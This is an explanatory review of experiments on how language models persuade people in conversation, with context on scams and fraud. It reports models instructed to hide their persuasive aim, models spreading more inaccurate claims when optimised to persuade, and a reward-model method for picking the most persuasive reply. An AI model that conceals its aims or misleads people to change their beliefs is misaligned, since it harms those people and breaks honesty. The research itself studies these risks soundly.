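# Persuasion by language models in long conversations, and its use in scams and manipulation

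## How persuasion by a chatbot is measured

A chatbot persuades when something it writes or says changes what a person believes or does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, defines persuasion as influence through communication, including rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority, without force or coercion. This definition covers both talking someone out of a conspiracy theory and talking someone into a fake investment. Researchers call such an ability dual-use, meaning that it can serve helpful or harmful ends, and the basic measurements don't distinguish between the two.

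Much of people's influence on one another happens in conversation. Campaigners talk to voters, doctors talk patients into healthier habits, and fraudsters talk to their victims, in some scams for weeks before any money moves. Until recently, a person had to do the persuading in each of these conversations. In 2025, people reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $929 million to confidence and romance fraud, according to the FBI. That year the bureau also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). That category includes cloned voices and forged documents as well as chat, so it doesn't show how much conversation alone contributed.

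### Four terms about language models

A large language model is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to produce, translate or summarise language. A chatbot is a large language model that people use through a chat window. In pre-training, the model picks up patterns from this text. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves in conversation, partly by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. They can make the model politer or more cautious at this stage, and they can also make it more persuasive.

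A system prompt is a standing instruction that the chatbot's operator gives the model before the conversation starts. Users normally don't see it. Experimenters rely heavily on system prompts because they can change the model's task while keeping everything else fixed. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a model whose system prompt instructed it to get them to sign a petition without revealing that aim. Other participants used the same chat window, but with a prompt to discuss a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics.

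The context window is all the text a model can refer to when it produces a reply. *Context windows*, technical documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to a "working memory", separate from what the model learned in training. A ten-turn chat fits easily, but weeks of correspondence may not. The operator then has to condense or drop the older messages, or the model will lose track of what the person told it.

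### The standard experiment

Most of the figures in this field come from one experimental design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant first rated their agreement with three statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100, and wrote a few lines explaining the rating. Most participants then talked by text with a model instructed by its system prompt to argue for a fixed position. The conversation lasted two to ten turns, where a turn is one message from the person and the model's reply. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again.

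The persuasive effect is the average final opinion of the people who had the persuasive conversation minus the average final opinion of a control group that did not. Researchers report it in percentage points (pp).

Studies use a control group because people's ratings drift even when nobody tries to persuade them. In an invented example, a thousand people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars". Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the closure, while the other half, the control group, talk to one about cooking.

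| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot arguing for closure | 45 | 58 | +13 |
| Chatbot talking about cooking | 45 | 49 | +4 |

The second group heard no argument about cars but still rose by 4 points, perhaps because a news story broke that afternoon, or because people who know they will be asked again think about the question in between. Since a coin toss decided who was in each group, the first group would also have risen by about 4 points without the argument. The persuasive effect is therefore 58 − 49 = 9 pp, rather than the first group's full rise of 13.

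Groups rarely start with exactly the same average rating, so analysts also adjust for each person's first rating. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) fit a regression that predicts each final rating from the first rating, the issue, the person's group and the number of conversations the person had already had. The regression also accounts for differences between individual persuaders and between individual participants. The coefficient on the group is the persuasive effect.

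An effect of 9 pp on such a scale means that people moved nine points on average, not that 9% of them changed sides. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people could have moved a long way. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, an effect of 9 pp means that nine more people in every 100 signed. The average condition in the 2025 experiments had an effect of 9.4 pp, and the effects of two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different post-training differed by 3.5 pp.

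The measured effect of a chatbot depends partly on what the control group does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a quarter of the participants chatted with the model about travel, and both of the 2026 studies by Hackenburg's group also used neutral chats. Comparison with a neutral chat removes the effects of answering a questionnaire twice and of having a pleasant conversation with a chatbot. It doesn't remove the effect of thinking about the issue, and someone who spends fifteen minutes on immigration policy might change their views without hearing a good argument. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversation, the control group recorded a short statement of their own views, so the comparison also removes the effect of their own deliberation. The models in that experiment were not instructed to persuade, because the aim was to measure how an opinionated chatbot affects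 people in everyday use, rather than how far a chatbot can shift their views when told to.

If people drop out of a study after random assignment, the groups may no longer be comparable. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, at somewhat different rates across conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reran the analysis assuming that those who left had not changed their views, using each person's first rating in place of the missing final one. The main results held.

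The first rating can anchor the second, because a person who has just entered 30 may feel bound to stay near 30. *The AI's Poker Face* addresses this by asking only one question about the belief and placing it among distractor questions on social media and climate change. The Hackenburg studies average the answers to three questions, which gives a steadier measurement but reminds people more strongly of their starting position. If anything, anchoring should make measured effects too small.

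Ratings taken only before and after a conversation also don't show how a belief changed in between. The standard design records the same result for someone whose rating jumps ten points in a single turn and someone whose rating climbs ten points gradually. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) collected a rating at every turn as well, in 255 four-turn conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5, and found that people's beliefs changed in quite different ways within a conversation.

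### Belief, intention, behaviour and payment

Studies use "persuasion" to describe several different outcomes. Beliefs and attitudes are recorded as ratings on a scale. An intention is what people tell the researcher they will do, behaviour is what they go on to do, and payment is behaviour that costs them money. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies whose outcomes included attitude change, policy support, compliance with a request, and how effective people judged a message to be. Some of these outcomes are only distantly related to behaviour.

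In the petition experiments, which involved 14,779 British adults, a signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. A conversation with the model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Yet the versions of the chatbot that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Both correlations rest on few data points, and the eight strategies all had fairly similar effects on signing, which would make a real correlation hard to see. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues have a good case against inferring behaviour from attitude scales.

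*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured something closer to a purchase. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue in which one title in five had been randomly marked as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Of the people using an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Participants could then swap their book for $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every condition, with no reliable difference between groups. So the chatbot had a very large effect on which book people picked, but no detectable effect on whether they preferred it to a dollar.

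These experiments all involve small sums. When Hackenburg's group compared a model with professional fundraisers, participants were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus. By contrast, reported losses in AI-related complaints to the FBI average roughly $40,000 per complaint. Experimenters cannot ethically test whether a conversation that persuades someone to give up £1 would also persuade them to give up their savings, and the laboratory figures should not be treated as an answer to that question.

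Most studies take the final rating within minutes of the last message. Measuring durability, the share of the effect still present weeks or months later, requires a second survey. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. The loss was larger over a longer gap in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, where an effect of 12.9 pp had shrunk to 1.9 pp after five to ten months. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

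How much this fading matters depends on the use. A campaign that talks to voters in spring needs the effect to last until an autumn election, while a fraudster needs it to last only until the victim transfers the money. Participants sometimes guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, and a neutral control chat does not rule this out. The small effect that remains many months later is hard to explain this way.

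### Turns, minutes and days

An "extended" conversation may be one that has more turns, takes more minutes, or continues over several days. The literature mixes these measures. Bengio and colleagues' table of experiments by length of interaction lists some in turns and others in minutes, and it also includes static messages that people read once and could not reply to.

Even for short chats, measuring length in turns can give a different ranking from measuring it in minutes. Conversations in the 2025 experiments averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes, while those in the 2026 comparison with human experts had a median of 6 turns but took 14 minutes. Which conversations count as longer depends on whether one attributes persuasion to the number of exchanges or to the time a person spends reading and thinking.

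*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, kept conversations going for a week and measured trust and compliance with a request. Over a week, people have time to reconsider, mention the conversation to a friend or look something up, but also to grow attached. A ten-turn conversation that takes fifteen minutes leaves little time for any of this, so whether or not it persuades people is weak evidence about what a week of messages would do.

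### From single messages to dialogue

Early experiments did not involve conversation. In Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), researchers chose 28 topics on which opinions were not yet firm, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each, 56 in all. For each claim, three people each wrote a defence of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated it again. The study had 3,832 participants.

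Each generation of models scored higher than the one before. The human arguments, whose writers were not experts in persuasion, had the highest average score. Their lead over the best model, Claude 3 Opus, was not statistically significant, though this does not show that the two were equally persuasive. Of the four prompts the researchers gave the models, the one that allowed invented facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments.

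In the control condition, which was unusual by later standards, participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed. This shows that people were not changing their ratings at random, but not how far their opinions about space exploration would have drifted between the two ratings without an argument. Measuring that drift would have required an untreated group rating the same claims. The comparison between models and people is still valid because both were tested with the same procedure, but the size of the shifts does not measure a persuasive effect in the sense of the worked example above.

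Anthropic said the study's limitations included its single-message format and the lack of any measure of behaviour or lasting change, and that it was already working on dialogue. Other groups also turned to dialogue. By 2025, Hackenburg's group had tested both formats in one experiment, where conversation persuaded people more than a 200-word message did.

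## Why a conversation persuades more than a single message

The best evidence that talking with a chatbot persuades people more than reading its arguments comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. They posted the results as a preprint in July 2025 and later published them in *Science* with a few figures revised. The experiments included 42,357 different people, or 76,977 participants when those who took part more than once are counted each time. Participants held about 91,000 persuasive conversations with 19 language models, on issues ranging from tax to carbon emissions.

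Two of the experiments compared conversation with a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4o, the message moved people 6.1 percentage points, and conversation moved them 2.94 points further. The researchers describe this as 41% more persuasive, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points, and conversation moved them 3.60 points further, or 52% more.

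A month later, the researchers surveyed participants from the GPT-4o experiment again.

| Persuasive effect (pp) | Immediately | One month later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 200-word message | 6.1 | 3.0 |

A month later, 36% of the conversation's effect remained, as did 42% in a second round of GPT-4o conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues rightly present this as evidence of durable attitude change. But the static message kept about half of its smaller effect, so the conversation's lead had almost disappeared. The estimates are imprecise (1.5 to 4.5 percentage points for the message, 2.1 to 4.2 for the conversation), and a lasting advantage of about a point is still possible. The evidence that conversation persuades more than a static message is therefore strong for the same day but weak for a month later.

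Earlier research had not shown a clear advantage for conversation, even on the day. Hackenburg and colleagues write that their result contrasts sharply with smaller studies, citing *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* by Argyle and colleagues (2025). *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* also found no significant difference between one-shot messages and interactive dialogue. Neither casts much doubt on the British result. A study with a few hundred people per group could easily miss a gap of three points. The meta-analysis compared models with human persuaders, so if conversation helps both equally, the difference between them stays the same. It also had only 12 estimates, and the two formats mostly used different models. All five interactive tests used GPT-4 or a Claude model, while five of the seven one-shot tests used the older GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

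It is harder to say why a conversation persuades more. A seven-turn exchange contains more text than a 200-word message, takes more of a person's time, and lets the chatbot answer that person's own objections. The experiments changed all three at once. The researchers did not have a group read the transcript of somebody else's conversation, which would have kept the amount of text the same and removed only the back-and-forth. They did vary the kind of chatbot people talked to very thoroughly, and that evidence narrows down the possible causes.

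### Model size

Bigger models persuaded more. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave ten open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They measured size by the amount of computation used in pre-training, and each tenfold increase added 1.83 percentage points to the persuasive effect. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved people by 1.2 percentage points, barely distinguishable from zero. The largest, with 405 billion, moved them by 8.7 percentage points.

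The pattern did not hold among models that companies had post-trained themselves, where a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 0.32 pp, with an uncertainty range of −1.18 to 1.85 pp. The most persuasive model in the study was the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, at 11.8 pp. It was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1 pp), both of which probably took far more computation to train. It also scored 3.5 pp higher than the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

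Hackenburg and colleagues attribute that last gap to post-training, assuming both releases are built on a model of the same size. If they are right, a few months of OpenAI's ordinary product work raised persuasiveness by more than a hundredfold increase in computation would. Extending the trend across all the models predicts that such an increase would add only 3.19 percentage points. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI's post-training methods are not public, the sizes of the commercial models are outside estimates, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far.

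### Training a model to persuade

The second experiment tested two post-training methods aimed directly at persuasion on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

In one method, called supervised fine-tuning, researchers trained the models to imitate the replies in 9,270 conversations from the first experiment. In these conversations, people had shifted their views more than predicted from their first rating, their background and the issue. The training added 0.26 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

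The other method used a reward model, a second model whose only job is to score replies. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. For each one they knew how the person had rated the issue before and afterwards.
2. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so that a five-turn conversation became five training examples of increasing length.
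3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much it would have persuaded the person by the end. They also had it predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which kept it from fitting too closely to quirks of the data.
4. In the new experiment, whenever a participant sent a message, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment).
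5. The reward model scored each candidate by its predicted effect on the person's final opinion.
6. The participant saw only the candidate with the highest score. At the next turn the process started again.

The reward model chooses among the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself. In a hypothetical case, the 12 candidates might have predicted effects of 5 to 11 percentage points, with an average of 8. The participant would then always receive the reply with a predicted effect of 11 points, rather than one that averages 8. This gain repeats at each turn to the extent that the predictions are right.

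| Persuasive effect (pp) | Ordinary post-training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

The reward model made the small Llama model 51% more persuasive. It became more persuasive than the 405-billion-parameter model without a reward model, and roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 percentage points in the same experiment.

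In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg describes this as showing that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones. The paper itself also concludes that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. Both claims need qualifying, because fine-tuning the small model did very little. The gain came from the scorer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o that scored every candidate reply, so the system that matched GPT-4o also contained a version of it. The system also depended on tens of thousands of recorded conversations with before-and-after ratings, which few people outside research have. A small scorer might work just as well, but these experiments did not try one.

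On the commercial models, the same technique added much less, an average of 0.63 pp on top of 9.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models generate very similar replies each time, leaving the reward model little to choose between. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because if the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 about 1.9. Generating more candidates therefore helps only slightly, while halving the spread halves the gain. The researchers also think their figures are a lower bound, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt. A reward model that could choose between, say, a story and a statistic would have more varied candidates.

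### Strategy and the number of claims

In each conversation, the system prompt gave the model one of eight randomly chosen strategies. One prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The others drew on research into human persuasion. For example, the "deep canvassing" prompt told the model to ask about the person's views and listen before arguing, and "moral reframing" told it to connect the issue to the person's own values. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in every conversation. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

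These are the results from the third experiment, which used only commercial models:

| Strategy | Effect compared with the basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts and evidence | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all strategies | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Parliamentary-style debate | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Telling people that others agree | −0.9 | 12.0 |
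| Moral reframing | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Across all three experiments, the prompt to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Strategies that psychologists might have expected to work, such as listening and storytelling, did no better than the basic prompt, and some did worse. Hackenburg and colleagues caution against concluding that listening and storytelling fail in general. People may find a chatbot less empathetic than a human canvasser, and a chatbot has no personal experience to tell stories about.

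Comparing strategies, the researchers estimate that each additional claim is associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested, and for 75% among the commercial models. The reward model fits this pattern, since it clearly raised both the number of claims and persuasion in the Llama models but hardly raised the number of claims in the commercial ones. To check that the counting method wasn't producing the result, the researchers repeated the analysis using participants' agreement that they had learned a lot, and found the same thing.

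If persuasion comes from claims, a machine that can produce them instantly should have an advantage over any person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this prediction in 2026 by comparing models with human experts.

Still, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The prompt to tell people that others agree produced 12 claims per conversation but was less persuasive than the basic prompt, which produced 4. Excluding conversations with the facts-and-evidence prompt, Grok-3 made about ten more claims per conversation than the August 2024 GPT-4o. At 0.30 pp per claim, that should have made it 3 pp more persuasive, but the actual difference was 0.5 pp, which could easily be chance.

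The 0.30 figure also explains only a small part of why conversation persuaded people more than the static message. In the second round of GPT-4o conversations, the model averaged about three claims per conversation, worth roughly 1 pp at that rate, but conversation beat the message by about 3 pp. Even if the 200-word message had contained no checkable claims, around two-thirds of the gap would remain unexplained. When GPT-4o used deep canvassing in that round, it made fewer than one claim per conversation but still moved people by between 7 and 8 pp. Claim density explains well why one chatbot conversation persuades more than another, but most of the effect of any conversation seems to come from something else, perhaps from reasoning that contains no checkable facts or from having one's own objections answered.

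### The cost in accuracy

Most of the models' claims were true. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the human fact-checkers.

Most of the methods that raised persuasion also lowered accuracy. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The March 2025 GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitation training, which had not made them more persuasive, raised their accuracy by 4.9 points.

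Among the ten models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater persuasiveness doesn't always come with lower accuracy. The trade-off appears when someone makes a given model more persuasive, either on purpose or as a side effect of making it a more appealing product.

The trade-off might arise because false claims are what persuades people, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one, or because false claims are a by-product of making many claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where several of the researchers work, leans towards the second explanation. Its summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker material instead.

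The researchers tested this by telling the large Llama model to use fabricated information in some conversations. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, and may have been slightly less so (a difference of −0.73 percentage points, with a range from −1.74 to +0.28). That favours the by-product reading, but the test was weak. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so both groups heard nearly the same mix of true and false claims. The result could have been different if one group had heard mostly false claims.

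Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive when the total number of claims was held fixed. In the third experiment, each additional claim was associated with 0.31 percentage points more persuasion, but for an inaccurate claim the increase was 0.30 points smaller, which is almost no increase. The researchers did not assign inaccuracy at random, so this is a correlation, and a model that gets facts wrong may also argue badly in other ways. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that lying is what makes the models persuasive.

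Anthropic's 2024 study points the other way, since the prompt that allowed invented facts produced its most persuasive arguments. Those arguments were single messages, so readers couldn't ask where a number came from, as they could in a conversation. This may explain the difference, but that is a guess, and the two studies also used different models, topics and prompts.

If the by-product reading is right, a developer could remove many of a model's falsehoods by making it check its claims, without making it much less persuasive. That would be good for public debate, but it would not reassure anyone whose main worry is that the model can change people's minds.

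### Personalisation

Since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for its claims about targeting voters in 2016, many people have assumed that the danger of machine persuasion comes from tailoring arguments to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. In the first experiment, the system prompt for half of the conversations included the person's initial rating of the issue and their written reasons for it. In the second, the researchers trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine more details, including age, education and party. In the second and third, they also gave the details to the reward model so that it could choose the best reply for that person.

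Tailoring added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the 8.5-point effect, and less than 1 point in every version. With so many participants, the researchers could be confident that this gain was real (between 0.22 and 0.64 points) but small compared with the effects of post-training or of prompting the model for facts and evidence. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, so the result suggests that people mostly respond to the same ones.

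Hackenburg and colleagues note that scholars disagree about personalised messages, with some warning of their outsized power and others finding limited effects or none. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* can't settle the dispute, because only one of its 12 estimates involved personalisation. More recently, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) suggests that replies to hateful or toxic posts can be more persuasive when they fit their context.

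These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The writer of a single message can tailor it only by knowing something about the reader in advance, whereas a chatbot can learn about the person during the conversation. Someone who opposes a policy will usually explain why within a turn or two, and the chatbot can respond to that even without a profile. The British experiments therefore measured what advance knowledge adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person, and a small effect there is compatible with a larger one for static messages. Half of the people who read the 200-word message received a personalised version, which could have tested this directly, but the published estimates cover only the conversations.

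The information was also limited to a rating, a few written lines and nine survey answers, which is much less than a chatbot might have after months of talking to somebody. We can infer little about that situation from the 0.43 pp figure.

### The estimated maximum, and whether people would sit through it

Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if someone used every method at once. They fitted a statistical model that predicted how persuasive each combination of chatbot, post-training, prompt and personalisation would be. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how far the people in them had shifted their views. They made the prediction for each conversation from data that excluded it, so that none would be picked just because it had happened to persuade someone.

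The maximum persuasive effect was 15.9 percentage points (pp), compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate (29.7% in the preprint). This is nearly seven inaccurate claims in a conversation of about ten minutes, compared with roughly one in the average condition. The maximum applies only to the methods and models in the study, the newest of which dates from spring 2025.

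All these results come from a paid survey. Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns, yet they stayed for seven on average, which the researchers take as a sign that they enjoyed the discussion. They may have, but they had also set aside time to answer questions, which a voter scrolling through a phone has not. The most persuasive conversations are long and full of information, and it is unclear how many people would choose to have them. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, and AISI raises the same doubt. Preliminary work by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, suggests that such conversations may be the hardest kind to bring about in real life.

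Which format shifts more opinion in total also depends on how many people each one reaches. In the GPT-4o results, a conversation moved a person's opinion about one and a half times as far as a message did. At that ratio, the message shifts more opinion in total if fewer than two people would hold the conversation for every three who would read the message. A month later, the two effects were almost equal, so by those figures the better format is whichever reaches more people.

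## Language models compared with skilled human persuaders

Early comparisons didn't settle whether chatbots persuade better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found models and people about equally persuasive on average, but results varied widely across its seven studies. The people in such studies were also rarely at their best. A crowd worker on a flat fee has little reason to argue hard for a policy that a researcher picked, so a model may win only because the worker didn't try hard.

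### Earlier comparisons

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested GPT-4 against human persuasion experts on divisive US political issues, with 4,955 participants. GPT-4 roughly matched the experts overall and did better on some issues, but both wrote static messages. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published the same year, reports an experiment in which 900 people held short debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some demographic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The human debaters were not paid extra for winning.

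*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for results. (The study first appeared with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author, and other papers still cite it under that name.) Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. During the quiz, either Claude or a person chatted with them and argued for an assigned answer. Human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose that answer. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned either the right answer or the wrong one.

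| Quiz taker's situation | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Overall, people chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for the human persuaders. When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude lowered people's accuracy nearly twice as much as the human persuaders did. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 had no reliable advantage overall, though it too misled people more often than the human persuaders had. That comparison reused the human results from the first study, so people were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

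Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question, almost entirely because people followed its false arguments less often as the quiz went on. The clearest drop came after a quiz taker had seen through one of these arguments, which Liu and colleagues defined as staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the other. From then on, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop after people saw through a human persuader. This reaction can protect people from a lying chatbot only if they already know some of the answers, and someone hearing about an unfamiliar investment has no such questions to test the chatbot with.

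Claude also wrote more than the human persuaders, about 70 words per question against 14, in roughly the same number of turns. The researchers looked for features of the text that could explain its advantage. When they tested all the features together, only the heavier use of words such as "completely" and "totally" was still clearly linked to the advantage, and the evidence for word count was borderline. Testing whether quantity mattered required an experiment that made a model write less.

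### Crowd workers, canvassers and champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with human persuaders in four experiments, reported in a paper first posted in June as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and later revised and retitled. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people in Britain held 18,978 conversations with a model or a person. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Three of the experiments concerned attitudes to ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning the Parthenon Marbles. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in 2025. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

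The researchers went to some trouble to find good human opponents and make them try.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | Models' lead (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
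| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers who competed in four elimination rounds over three weeks. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted for the policy positions they expected to defend best, and everyone else had to argue the positions they chose.

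The four best persuaders in each of these three groups won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters could also earn a bonus for every conversation, calculated as £15 times their effectiveness relative to the model. The bonus averaged about £8. Random laypeople could win only £10, for finishing in the top tenth.

The models moved people by about 12.9 percentage points, and even the debaters managed less than two-thirds of that. Selecting good amateurs helped a lot, but years of competitive debating added only about another point. The canvassers did no better than the amateurs, probably because they had learned to persuade people on doorsteps and in the street, and could not use much of that skill when typing to an anonymous stranger.

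An average could hide a few exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the models' effect. The highest was 9.9 pp, for a debater, against 13.9 pp for the models in those experiments. However, the method could hide an exceptional persuader because it pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, most strongly for those who held few conversations. Random laypeople held about eight each. When the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the models' effect, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone were equally good. A few rare people may be able to match the models, but this group can't have included many of them.

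The models outperformed the human persuaders on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was much larger among people who began by disagreeing (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) than among those who already mostly agreed (3.7 points at the 75th). This is partly because a person who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 10 points.

### Slowing the model down

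In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for a rematch after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the model that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the model would have written at any point in those conversations.

The debaters wrote messages 19% longer than in their first attempt and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage point to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the increase could have been due to chance. The models' effect was still 4.1 points larger.

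In the first experiment, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while a model's averaged 294 words and began in under a second. So for some participants in the rematch, the researchers also had the model write about 51 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before each message.

Getting the length right was harder than it sounds, because models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers reset the instruction every day, using

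target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which brings the overall average back to 51 if the model complies.

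At this pace, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 pp, with a range from −1.7 to +1.6). The slowed models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models at full speed, although their conversations had as many turns. So the models' advantage in this setting depends on how much text they can produce in a given time. They had no detectable advantage over the coached debaters in how well they argued per word.

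The slowed models were still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and about five points ahead of the random laypeople in the first experiment. Models don't need to outperform champion debaters for their misuse to be a concern.

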